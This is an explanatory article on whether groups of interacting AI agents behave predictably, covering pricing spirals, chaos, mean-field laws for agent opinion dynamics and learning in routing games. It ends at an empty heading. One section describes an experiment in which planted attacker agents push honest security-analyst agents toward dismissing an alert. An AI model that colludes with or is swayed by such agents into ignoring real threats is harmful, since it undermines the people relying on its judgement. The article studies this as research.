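# Predictability of interactions among different AI systems competing for the same task or resource

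## What it means for interacting AI systems to be predictable

AI systems from different developers increasingly work in the same market, on the same radio channel or on the same body of code. Each system's result then depends partly on what the others do, and usually nobody has designed the combination or tested it as a whole. It is an open question whether such combinations follow patterns that an observer could rely on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a wider concern that includes this question. People also mean different things by "predictable", and a very simple case from 2011, which involved no modern AI, helps distinguish the meanings.

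### Two pricing rules and a textbook

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics textbook. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a copy, found both priced at well over a million dollars, while used copies started at $35.54 (*Algorithmic traders gone wild*, 2011). He kept reloading the page until he worked out why. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook, making its own copy slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

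UPI (2011) reported the same multipliers, and the prices match them. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* lists the two copies at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 on the first day, a ratio of 1.270589. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, and so needed a margin.

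Together, the two pricing rules make no sense, because each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, an increase of almost 27 percent. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two rounds should give $3,536,675, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Ten rounds should give $23,698,697. The price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93, about $41 lower, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the multipliers.

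The starting price is unknown, but it has little effect on how long the climb took. From $134.97, the number of rounds is ln(23,698,656 / 134.97) / ln(1.2684), or about 51. From $35.54, it is about 56. At one round a day, that is seven or eight weeks in which apparently neither owner checked the prices. Nine years later, Fortune (2020) still used the book to explain strange prices online.

So neither owner foresaw the outcome, although anyone who knew both rules, not just one, could have computed it with simple arithmetic.

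The calculation also stopped working on April 19. The two rules imply a price of about $30 million for that day, but profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, because somebody had intervened. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credits profnath, while UPI reported that it was probably an Amazon employee. By April 23 Anderson found the price back up at $237.19. The old multipliers don't produce that number. Starting from $134.97, they take bordeebook to $171.20, $217.15 and $275.45, with profnath just below each time, so something had changed again. A forecaster using the old rules would have been right to within a few dollars for ten days and then wrong without warning.

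### Shared niches and the systems in them

The market for that textbook was a small *shared niche*, meaning one task, market or limited resource on which several systems act at once, so that each one's result depends on the others. The programs in it were *heterogeneous*, meaning they differed in model, developer, learning rule or instructions (here, only in the instructions). If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the product of their multipliers would have been 0.9966 and the price would have halved about every 200 rounds; if both had used bordeebook's, the price would have risen 61 percent a round. An owner who tested either program against a copy of itself would therefore have gotten the wrong forecast.

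*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a present-day case with more at stake. In a hospital ward, AI-equipped monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers may have to share a single wireless channel. Each device decides for itself, moment by moment, whether to transmit, without knowing how much the channel can carry or how many other devices there are. If too many transmit at once, urgent alerts arrive late or get lost.

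A codebase can be a shared niche too. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering among the fields where several AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) already work on the same problem. Suppose one agent renames a function while another is halfway through a change that uses the old name. Each change may work alone, but the merged program breaks. This can happen even if the agents aren't rivals, as long as each one's success depends on what the others have just done. Online markets remain the third example, though sellers' software may now learn from experience instead of applying a fixed multiplier.

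That last change makes forecasting harder. According to an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, older autonomous systems followed a known set of rules, whereas agents built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. These agents have no fixed multiplier like the ones Eisen found, so an observer has to estimate how each agent tends to respond. The estimates are useful only if they amount to a *regularity*, meaning a relation between measurable conditions and outcomes that holds on cases not used to find it. Eisen's multipliers held on new cases for about a week. For agents from different laboratories, even running this test is difficult, because somebody has to bring the agents together, and SIPRI found no framework that required or enabled the laboratories to do so.

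### Four questions inside one word

Someone who asks whether the devices on the hospital channel behave predictably may be asking whether anyone can make a *trajectory forecast*, a step-by-step prediction of what will happen in the ward tonight. The easier version, a *one-step forecast*, starts from what the devices are doing now and predicts their next move. The harder version, a *rollout*, starts from the opening state alone and predicts the whole course, feeding each predicted step into the next, so errors can accumulate. Eisen could do both, but with less tidy systems, one-step forecasts can be good even when rollouts are useless.

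They may instead want to know how often the channel will fail over a thousand nights. This calls for a *distribution forecast*, which gives the frequency of each kind of outcome over many runs but doesn't predict the outcome of any particular run. Insurers rely on such forecasts. El and colleagues treat forecasting a distribution and predicting a single run as separate tasks in their experiments on groups of language-model agents that discuss a question. They ran each configuration four times with the same personas, question and network of contacts, and sorted the groups by whether the opening majority survived, weakened or lost. Forecasting the proportions of these outcomes is a different task from predicting, for example, which agent will change its mind in round three.

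Whether the system settles is a separate question from whether it can be predicted. A group of agents may be certain to end up in agreement, but a forecast of the run still fails if nobody can tell beforehand which answer they will agree on. A price that keeps repeating the same cycle is easy to predict even though it never settles.

Predicting which state a group of AI systems will settle in doesn't show whether that state is acceptable, so predictability isn't evidence of safety, nor is erratic behaviour evidence of danger. If seven devices all transmit in every round on a channel with room for two, the result is stable and completely predictable, and patients are harmed. Demand that varies erratically between two and five devices on a channel with room for six is unpredictable but safe. Whether a state is acceptable also depends on whose interests are considered, since high prices that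 suit two sellers don't suit the buyer.

### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

In the mathematics of systems that change over time, a *fixed point* is a state that a system stays in once it gets there. The booksellers' programs had no fixed point at any positive price, because every round multiplied the price by 1.2684. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $500, its price would have climbed to $500 and profnath's to $499.15, and both would have stayed there. If someone had then lowered bordeebook's price to $400, it would have returned to $500 after one round. A fixed point is *stable* if small disturbances die out in this way. A stable fixed point can still be a bad outcome, as this one would be for anyone who wanted to buy the book.

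A *cycle* is a sequence of states that repeats. If bordeebook's program reset its price to $134.97 whenever the next price would exceed $1,000, the price would repeat the same nine rising values forever.

*Chaos* is behaviour that follows a rule and stays within bounds, but in which tiny differences grow exponentially, so that long trajectory forecasts fail. A standard textbook equation shows this. Let x be the fraction of devices that use a channel in one round, and let the fraction in the next round be 4x(1 − x). Use of the channel nearly quadruples when few devices are on it and collapses when nearly all of them are. No real device works like this, but the equation is a simple way to illustrate chaos. Suppose one run starts at x = 0.300 and another at 0.301. After four rounds they are at 0.022 and 0.018, close enough that an observer would still take them for the same run. After eight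 rounds they are at 0.448 and 0.719.

That rule is deterministic, and the long-run distribution of its outcomes can also be forecast. From almost any starting point, more than 90 percent of the devices crowd onto the channel in about 20 percent of rounds over the long run. This forecast may be all an engineer needs to decide how much capacity to install, but it can't be used to decide whether round 40 is a good moment to send an alert.

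### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The *Lyapunov exponent* puts a number on this. It is the average rate at which a small difference between two runs grows, if it is positive, or shrinks, if it is negative. With an exponent of 0.5 per round, a small difference grows on average by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, each round. The review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, derives from this how long a forecast stays useful:

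forecast horizon ≈ ln(tolerated error / initial error) / Lyapunov exponent

If the exponent is 0.5, the initial measurement is off by 0.001, and the user can tolerate an error of 0.1, the ratio of the errors is 100. Its natural logarithm is 4.6, and dividing by the exponent gives a forecast horizon of about 9 rounds. An instrument ten times as accurate raises the ratio to 1,000 and the horizon to almost 14 rounds. Each further tenfold improvement adds only about 4.6 rounds, so forecasting 50 rounds ahead would require knowing the starting state to within about one part in a trillion. Halving the exponent doubles the horizon, so changing how strongly the systems react to each other can extend the forecast more than measuring them more accurately.

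The channel equation gives a quick check. Its exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the same two errors give a horizon of 6.6 rounds. The two runs above are 0.06 apart after six rounds and 0.11 apart after seven.

A prediction horizon given in rounds means little without the length of a round. Nine rounds of daily repricing give an owner more than a week to notice a problem, but devices that decide ten times a second finish nine rounds in less than a second, before anyone could notice.

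The formula applies to motion that stays within bounds. The textbook's price therefore doesn't count as chaotic, even though a gap of a few dollars between two possible starting prices would also have grown exponentially. The price itself grew just as fast, so someone who misjudged the starting price by 1 percent would have misjudged the peak by 1 percent. The exponent is also an average over a very long run, and over a handful of rounds errors may grow faster or slower than this average rate.

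The formula also assumes that the rule is known, which is a more serious limitation for AI agents. Boffetta and colleagues count imperfect knowledge of the rule as a further source of unpredictability, and chance as another. Two runs of the same language-model agents can diverge because the models' random choices differed, even without chaos. To distinguish chaos from chance, an experimenter can rerun the system from slightly different starting states with the same random draws, and then from one starting state with fresh draws. Only the first comparison measures sensitivity to the starting state. The two sources are much harder to distinguish in a live market, where nobody controls the draws or can restart the day.

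There are three main views on how predictable groups of real AI systems are. El and colleagues argue that such groups follow compact laws, so an observer can forecast how a group's opinions will develop from a few measurable quantities. Theorists who study learning in games have shown that systems that keep adapting to one another may never settle, and can behave chaotically even in very simple games. Others hold that predictability depends on conditions, such as small differences in which systems take part or, as Johnson argues, how much of the resource there is for each system competing for it.

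## The view that groups of AI agents follow compact laws

It is hard to predict a crowd's behavior from its members, mainly because people are hard to measure. If someone answers the same question two hundred times, the later answers depend on the earlier ones. A language-model agent remembers nothing of earlier queries, so an experimenter can describe a situation in a prompt, query the agent repeatedly, count how often it picks each option, then change one detail and repeat. The result is a *response function*, the measured probability that an agent acts a certain way given what it sees others do. If agents respond in a group as they did when measured, the experimenter can use the response function to compute what the group will do.

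The case for compact laws is that this works, and that the response function usually comes down to a few numbers.

### One number for following the majority

The simplest version comes from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. They gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options at random. Then, one at a time, agents received a list of the others' current choices and chose again. The prompts didn't tell the agents to agree or reward them for it.

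Let x be the lead of option A, meaning the number of agents on A minus the number on B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone has chosen A and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks A closely followed the curve

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βx)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, differs from model to model. At β = 0 an agent tosses a coin, and at a very high β it always joins the majority.

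Suppose β is 2 and 60 of 100 agents are on A, so A's lead, x, is 0.2. Then tanh(0.4) is 0.38, and an agent that chooses again picks A with probability 0.69. Once enough agents have chosen again, about 69 are on A, the lead is 0.38, and the probability rises to 0.82. The process levels off where x = tanh(βx), which for β = 2 means a lead of 0.96, or about 98 agents on A. If β is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16 and keeps shrinking. The value β = 1 separates the two cases. This calculation is a *mean-field theory* because it replaces the many individual influences on an agent with their average.

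Complete agreement takes a stronger majority force β. In a unanimous group, an agent that chooses again picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. De Marzo and colleagues set the threshold for agreement where the expected number of dissenters falls below one, which happens when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. For most models, β also weakens as the group grows, so beyond some size the group practically never agrees completely. They estimate that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. When they ran groups of 50 agents 20 times per model, GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement every time and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

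Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that every model tested "obeys the same mathematical law, with only one number changing between them". That is slightly too strong, because GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit the curve and tended to go against small majorities. The formula also can't predict which option an evenly split group will choose, since it treats both options alike.

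### Friendly and unfriendly contacts

Each of De Marzo's agents saw only a list of the whole group's choices. El and colleagues set up something closer to a discussion. They connected 32 agents at a time in a network and gave them a question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. Each agent had a persona, which was either a worked solution to a different mathematics problem or a short profile of a person. Over eight rounds, the agents sent each other two-sentence messages and reconsidered their answers.

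Each link in the network was either positive or negative. Messages over a positive link were presented to the agent as coming from sources it tends to agree with, and messages over a negative link as coming from sources it tends to disagree with. Four models, 60 questions, ten networks and four repeats of each combination gave 9,600 groups, and further experiments brought the total to more than 10,000.

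The forecasting rule ignores the text of the messages. It uses only each agent's current answer s, which is +1 or −1:

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(β⁺ ΣJ⁺ᵢⱼsⱼ + β⁻ ΣJ⁻ᵢⱼsⱼ + β₀ Σ|Jᵢⱼ|sⱼ + gᵢ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 0.5. J⁺ is 1 for a friendly link, J⁻ is −1 for an unfriendly one, and each is 0 otherwise. gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. The three β's are the couplings, which set how strongly contacts influence the agent. Every contact has a base weight of β₀, which a friendly link raises to β₀ + β⁺ and an unfriendly one lowers to β₀ − β⁻.

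Suppose these weights are 1.0 and 0.3, and an agent leans slightly towards −1, with g = −0.3. Two of its friendly contacts answer +1, one answers −1, and its only unfriendly contact answers +1. The sum is 1.0 × (2 − 1) + 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the agent will probably answer +1 in the next round.

The rule comes from the physics of magnets, where a single β is enough because friendly and unfriendly contacts have equal and opposite effects. For language models, the single-β version often did little better than guessing, because the effects were not equal and opposite. The fitted weight of a friendly contact was between 0.99 and 3.03, depending on the model and type of question, while the weight of an unfriendly contact never exceeded 0.73. The unfriendly weight was also usually positive, so agents drifted towards the answers of sources they supposedly disagreed with. Groups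 therefore tended towards consensus and seldom stayed divided into two camps.

### How good the forecasts are

Agents seldom change their answers, so a rule that predicts an agent will keep its current answer can be right most of the time. For one model on the mathematics problems, this rule was right 87 percent of the time. El and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*. They sorted the cases into four groups, by whether the agent changed its answer and whether it ended on +1 or −1, and averaged the accuracy across the groups. The rule scores 50 percent on this measure.

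On questions it hadn't been fitted to, the three-coupling rule scored 75 to 86 for one-step forecasts and 61 to 77 for rollouts, which it predicted from the opening answers alone. The rule counts as a regularity because it uses just 19 fitted numbers for each model and type of question and, for GPT-4o-mini, also worked on kinds of network absent from the fitting data.

In rollouts, the three-coupling rule sometimes barely outperforms a simpler rule that ignores the links and lets each agent respond only to the group's average opinion. On mathematics problems with new networks, the three-coupling rule scored 68.4 for the model Gemma, and the simpler rule scored 68.3. Knowing which agents talk to each other greatly improved predictions of the next move, but sometimes added almost nothing to predictions of the whole discussion.

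El and colleagues also used the rule to explain why weak opinions become strong. They divided everything inside σ by a "temperature", so that a higher temperature means more random answers. Above a critical temperature a group stays undecided, and below it the group settles on a common answer or splits into opposing camps. The fitted groups were below the critical temperature for every model and both types of question. This tendency to commit can help or harm. On mathematics problems, groups corrected a wrong majority more often than they abandoned a right one. On political statements, however, three of the four models drifted to the right, and for Gemma the share of right-leaning groups rose from 75 to 96 percent.

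Each of these groups used a single model, with only the personas varying. The test that matters most for systems from different developers had 64 agents, half of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every persona appeared twice, once on each model. The balanced accuracies were:

| Forecasting rule | Political, one-step | Political, rollout | Mathematics, one-step | Mathematics, rollout |
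|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the known answers | 50.0 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Respond to the group average | 57.3 | 56.3 | 75.0 | 70.9 |
| Three couplings | 81.9 | 70.4 | 80.0 | 67.4 |

So a mixed group of recent models was about as predictable as the groups of small ones, although the simpler group-average rule predicted the mathematics rollouts best. But El and colleagues fitted the rule to this same mixed group, on the same network, and changed only the questions. They didn't measure each model separately and then compute how the mixture would behave, which someone would need to do before letting strangers' agents interact.

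Compact laws may be difficult to find for groups of different AI models. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models by having each exchange a single answer and explanation with a peer that disagreed. How persuasive a model was depended on which model it was talking to. Some models that almost never changed their answers on their own were among the easiest to persuade, and a small model could change the answer of a much larger one. Seven models make 42 combinations of persuader and listener, so the number of measurements grows quickly with the number of models.

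### Two contacts of ten and twenty of a hundred

The accuracy of a response function also depends on which inputs it records. Baumann and Starnini (2026) showed this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* by simulating how posts spread on a social network. They ran 1,000 agents on the small open-weight model Mistral 7B and had a few of them share a political post. When an agent's contacts had shared the post, they told the agent that m of the k accounts it followed supported it, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether to share it too.

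The response function f(m, k) is the probability of a yes answer. Baumann and Starnini measured it with 200 queries for each pair of m and k, covering nearly every k up to 155. This took about two million queries per post.

When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so a response function that depends only on the fraction can't fit both. A threshold set at a fixed number of contacts doesn't fit either, because sharing became more likely than not when roughly 6 or 7 of 20 contacts had shared the post, 9 to 15 of 50, and 12 to 18 of 152.

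To get from single decisions to the spread of a post, Baumann and Starnini first accounted for repeated exposure. An agent that declines to share a post decides again each time another contact shares it. If its chance of sharing is 5 percent after one contact has shared, 20 percent after two and 50 percent after three, the probability that it declines all three times is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38. The probability that it shares at one of those three decisions is therefore 0.62.

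The rest is a mean-field calculation. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared the post. The value of q determines how many sharing contacts an agent with k links is likely to have, and therefore how likely it is to share. Averaging over all the agents gives a new value of q. The calculation starts at q = 0 and repeats until q stops changing, and this fixed point gives the final number of sharers.

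The same calculation predicts tipping points. With few initial sharers, q settles at a low value and the post stops spreading. Once there are enough initial sharers, the low fixed point disappears and q climbs to a much higher one. The post then reaches most of the network, although no agent has changed how it behaves. In the full simulations, on random networks with an average of five contacts per agent, about 6 to 21 percent of agents had to be initial sharers for a post to reach half the agents, depending on the post. The calculation matched these tipping points well, although a post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted.

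Leaving out k caused large errors in both directions. Baumann and Starnini repeated the calculation with the measured curves averaged over all values of k. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the averaged curve predicted that almost any post would spread widely from a tiny starting share of agents, while the full measurement showed that 4 to 13 percent were needed. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, the averaged curve underestimated the spread. An agent with one sharing contact out of three shared that post 82 percent of the time, but the averaged curve gave 45 percent and failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the network. The direction of the error depends on the post, so there is no standard correction.

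Baumann and Starnini say that the good match was to be expected. Their agents have no memory and know nothing about their contacts except m and k, so f(m, k) describes the agents' behavior completely. The experiment is a good test of the step from individual to group behavior. It provides less evidence about agents that remember past dealings or read each other's arguments, because each of those adds another variable to measure. It also covers only one model, one prompt and four posts.

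### A forecast made before the attack

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) recorded their forecasts before running the tests. Twelve agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B, acted as security analysts who had to escalate or dismiss the same alert. They met in random pairs, and each chose without seeing its partner's current choice. Each agent had a memory that held both choices from its last five encounters. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that matching their partner would gain points and differing would lose points.

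For 15 rounds, all the agents were honest. Attackers that always chose to dismiss the alert then replaced some of them. The aim was to use only the logs from the honest rounds to forecast how often the remaining honest agents would dismiss the alert.

From those logs, Magistrali and Shani calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its five remembered partners did. The forecast assumes that attackers make dismissals more common in agents' memories but don't change how an agent responds to any given number of them. Let m now stand for the rate at which honest agents dismiss, and k for the number of attackers. The probability that a remembered partner dismissed is then

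φ = [(12 − k) × m + k] / 12

This gives the chance of each value of d from 0 to 5, and averaging g(d) over those chances gives F(m; k), the rate at which honest agents will dismiss in response. The forecast is the rate that reproduces itself:

m* = F(m*; k)

Readers can work out the case of two attackers by hand if they replace the measured curve with a straight line, using two numbers from the paper. The fitted dismissal rate without attackers is 0.537. Near that level, each extra percentage point of dismissals that agents see raises their own rate by 0.466 points.

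When the attackers arrive, the honest agents are still dismissing at a rate of 0.537, so φ is (10 × 0.537 + 2) / 12 = 0.614. That is 0.077 above the old level, and the honest agents raise their rate by 0.466 × 0.077 = 0.036, to 0.573. They then see more dismissals from each other too, so their rate keeps rising. Repeating the calculation from 0.573 gives 0.587, then 0.592, and the rate settles at 0.596.

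Magistrali and Shani used the whole measured curve to forecast a rate of 0.599, and the measured rate was 0.606. For four attackers they forecast 0.654 and measured 0.658, and for five they forecast 0.680 and measured 0.685. Each measured rate is an average over four runs.

In the straight-line version, the slope is below 1, so each round of influence is smaller than the last and the rate should settle at a single steady value. It should also fall back once the attackers leave. After honest newcomers replaced six attackers, the average rate did return to about 0.53, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30.

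These are some of the best forecasts in this literature, but the test was easier than it looks. Magistrali and Shani counted a forecast as a success if it came within 0.05. Guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed, although with an average error five times as large. In groups of up to 48 agents, the forecasts stayed within 0.05 but were consistently too high. For a slightly different alert, the same method underestimated the rate under attack by 0.07 to 0.11.

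When Magistrali and Shani built the response function by showing invented histories to a single agent, it overestimated the honest group's dismissal rate by 0.18, so they needed logs of agents that had interacted. They also couldn't repeat the exercise with models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, which dismissed either almost all of these alerts or almost none, leaving no gradual response to measure.

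### Hidden anchors

In the classical models of opinion, each person moves towards the others or back towards their own starting point, so the group can never leave the range of its initial opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) found that groups of language models do leave that range. In the experiment, three agents running the same model discussed which disease would explain a set of symptoms, and their confidence in the correct disease often rose above the highest value any of them had started with.

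They explain this with a hidden *anchor*, an opinion that keeps pulling on an agent whatever its neighbour says:

new opinion = old opinion − α × (old opinion − neighbour's opinion) − β × (old opinion − anchor)

Suppose an agent gives the correct disease a probability of 0.5, its neighbour gives it 0.4, and the agent's anchor is 0.8. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.34, the neighbour lowers the agent's probability by 0.02 and the anchor raises it by 0.10. The agent's new probability is 0.58, higher than either agent's at the start.

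Nobody can observe an anchor directly, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from how opinions moved. Under this rule, a group must settle within the range of its members' anchors, and the real discussions did so in 60 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. A forecaster who knows only the initial opinions may therefore misjudge where the group will settle.

Pokharel and Dantu tested whether anchors improved the fit only because they gave the rule more numbers to adjust. They fitted the rule to two runs of each case and used it to predict a third run. For Llama-3.1-70B, anchors explained 44 percent of the variation in how opinions moved, compared with about 5 percent for the classical models. For Qwen3-32B, anchors made no real difference on average. For gpt-oss-20b, they made the predictions much worse than assuming the average movement. The anchor law is therefore well supported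 for one of the three models. If models differ in the form of the rule, and not only in its numbers, a group of different models may not follow a single compact law.

### What the forecasts leave out

A rule that fits well may still not predict how a particular group will end up. El and colleagues ran each group four times. The runs differed only in the random sampling of the models' answers, yet they frequently ended in different categories, with the opening majority surviving in one run and losing in another. One run's outcome was often a poor guide to the next, and no rule based on the starting conditions could have predicted the outcomes much better.

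For this reason, El and colleagues claim only to forecast the distribution. They simulated their fitted rule many times with random draws and compared the simulated share of groups in each category with the real share. The shares differed by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics problems and 5 for political statements, and the largest gap was about 10. That would be accurate enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether discussion improves answers overall.

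A more technical objection concerns how researchers choose the rule. They usually fit it to predict the next move, assuming that a rule that does this better will also better predict the group's behavior. Itkin (2026) tested this assumption in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, using 9,455 of El and colleagues' public records.

Itkin compared rules that used only the group's average opinion with rules that also used the opinions of each agent's contacts. The extra information improved one-step predictions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. It usually improved forecasts of the group's average opinion too, but by much less. When both the questions and the networks were new, the average improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it became clear once Itkin added information about personas and questions.

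For Llama on political statements, with new networks, knowing the contacts' opinions cut the one-step prediction loss from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the error in the group's predicted average opinion from 0.421 to 0.531, on a scale from −1 to 1. A rule that ignored all interaction had an error of only 0.171. Itkin picked this case after seeing the results because the two measures moved so clearly in opposite directions. It isn't typical, but it shows that the assumption can fail badly.

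A rule that predicts individual agents well can still predict the group poorly. If a rule overestimates every agent's chance of agreeing by 5 percentage points, it also overestimates the group's average by 5 points. A rule that is off by 10 points in random directions is less accurate about each agent but nearly right about the group, because its errors mostly cancel. When a rule is used to simulate several rounds, a shared error also carries over from one round to the next. A rule meant for forecasting groups therefore has to be tested on groups.

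### Agreement and competition

The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments had agents competing for something scarce, where each does better by avoiding what the others choose. Magistrali and Shani's agents gained by matching their partners. In the discussion experiments, agents were trying to answer a question, and one agent's right answer didn't make another's less valuable. On the simulated social network, an agent that shared a post didn't stop others from sharing it.

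An engineer could still use the method by measuring how likely a hospital device is to transmit after seeing a given amount of traffic, then solving for the fixed point in the same way. But the response would now slope downwards, because heavy traffic is a reason to wait. Suppose that half the devices transmit at the fixed point, and that each extra percentage point of traffic in one round lowers the traffic in the next by 1.5 points. If 52 percent of the devices happen to transmit, the next rounds bring 47 percent, 54.5 percent and 43.25 percent. The swings keep growing, so the devices never settle at the fixed point, even though the calculation finds it correctly.

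The models in these experiments also stayed the same throughout. If an agent learns from its results, its response function changes as it competes, so a curve measured earlier may no longer describe its behavior.

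## The view that competing learners need never settle

When several systems learn at once, each one changes the conditions the others are adapting to. Their behavior can cycle forever or become chaotic, even when they all follow the same short, known rule and nothing is random.

### Two routes and one rule

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied many users who repeatedly choose between two routes, which could be roads, servers or radio channels. Each route gets slower in proportion to the number of users on it.

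Let N be the number of users and x the fraction on route 1. Route 1 costs each of its users αNx, and route 2 costs each of its users βN(1 − x), in units that make α + β = 1. The costs are equal when x = β, and this balanced fraction is usually called b. If β is 0.7, the costs balance when 70 percent of users are on route 1. This balance is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In this game, it also has the lowest total cost.

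The users learn by *multiplicative weights*, a standard algorithm in machine learning. Each user keeps a weight for each route and picks a route with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the user multiplies each weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, where ε is the learning rate, so the weights of higher-cost routes shrink faster.

The ratio of the two weights is the odds of choosing route 1, x / (1 − x). The difference in cost between the routes is αNx − βN(1 − x), which simplifies to N(x − b). One round therefore multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)^(N(x − b)). With a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)), this factor becomes exp(−a(x − b)), and solving for the new fraction x' gives

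x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

The number *a* measures how strongly the users as a group react to a difference in cost. It grows with the number of users and with how fast they learn.

The rule is easier to analyse with the logarithm of the odds, z = ln(x / (1 − x)), because each round then only subtracts something:

z' = z − a(x − b)

Suppose x is a small distance d above b. This puts z above its balanced value by d / (b(1 − b)), and the next round subtracts ad. Multiplying by b(1 − b) converts the result back into a distance in x:

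d' ≈ [1 − ab(1 − b)] × d

The distance shrinks only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the balance is stable when ab(1 − b) < 2. For b = 0.7, b(1 − b) is 0.21, and the threshold is a = 2 / 0.21, or about 9.5.

With a learning rate of 1 percent, the crowd reaches this threshold at about 950 users. Lowering the rate to 0.1 percent only raises the threshold to about 9,500. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any fixed learning rate, however small, a large enough crowd is unstable. The users all see that the same route is slow, and too many of them leave it at once.

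### Four crowds

The table shows the percentage of users on route 1 for four values of a. Each crowd has b = 0.7 and starts with 60 percent on route 1.

| Round | a = 8 | a = 12 | a = 16 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 77 | 83 | 88 | 92 |
| 2 | 66 | 50 | 29 | 13 |
| 3 | 73 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 68 | 45 | 72 | 97 |
| 5 | 71 | 94 | 66 | 13 |
| 6 | 69 | 47 | 78 | 100 |
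| 7 | 71 | 93 | 49 | 97 |
| 8 | 70 | 46 | 96 | 13 |

The crowd is easy to forecast when a is 8 or 12. At a = 8, it overshoots by less each time and settles at 70 percent. At a = 12, it ends up alternating between about 46 and 94 percent.

At a = 16 there is no visible pattern. A second run that starts at 60.1 percent instead of 60 stays close to the first for several rounds, but by round 12 the two are at 47 and 62 percent. Over the first 16 rounds, a tiny difference in z grows by a factor of about 1.6 per round on average, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of roughly 0.46. For an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the horizon formula gives a prediction horizon of about 10 rounds.

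The last column is regular again, with three values that repeat. Chotibut and colleagues proved that whenever b isn't exactly 0.5, a strong enough reaction produces a three-step cycle. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a rule of this kind with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other length, and a vast set of starting points from which any two runs keep approaching each other and separating again. Mathematicians call this Li–Yorke chaos. The crowd at a = 20 meets the definition, yet the run in the table is predictable because the three-step cycle attracts it. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos therefore shows that irregular runs exist, but not that a typical run is irregular.

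If the routes are identical (b = 0.5), chaos never appears in this model. Above a = 8, the crowd alternates between two states, a pattern an observer could forecast perfectly. For large a, almost everyone takes one route in one round and the other route in the next, and the total cost approaches twice the minimum, the worst possible value.

### The average and the peaks

One quantity stays predictable in all four columns. Adding up the changes in z over T rounds gives

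z_T = z₀ − a × (sum of all the x − b)

and therefore

average of x − b = (z₀ − z_T) / (aT)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that z stays bounded. It does, because z falls by at most a(1 − b) whenever x is above b and rises by at most ab whenever x is below b. From any start that isn't extreme, z stays within a band of width a, so the average load on route 1 is within 1/T of b, or within one percentage point after 100 rounds. In the two runs at a = 16, which differed widely in round 12, the load on route 1 averages 70.0 and 69.9 percent over the first 16 rounds.

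This is a strict regularity, and a forecaster needs only b to use it. But the average doesn't constrain the peaks. Route 1 settles at 70 percent in the first crowd, but repeatedly carries about 94 percent in the second and over 99 percent in the third and fourth. An engineer who sized the route for the average load plus a modest margin would see it overloaded repeatedly.

The swings also waste users' time. Chotibut and colleagues showed that the total time users spend exceeds the minimum by a fraction equal to the average of (x − b)² divided by b(1 − b). This excess is 27 percent for the two-step cycle at a = 12, 28 percent over the first 16 rounds of the irregular run at a = 16, and 78 percent for the three-step cycle at a = 20, so the largest of the three comes from a regular cycle.

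### Fast and slow learners together

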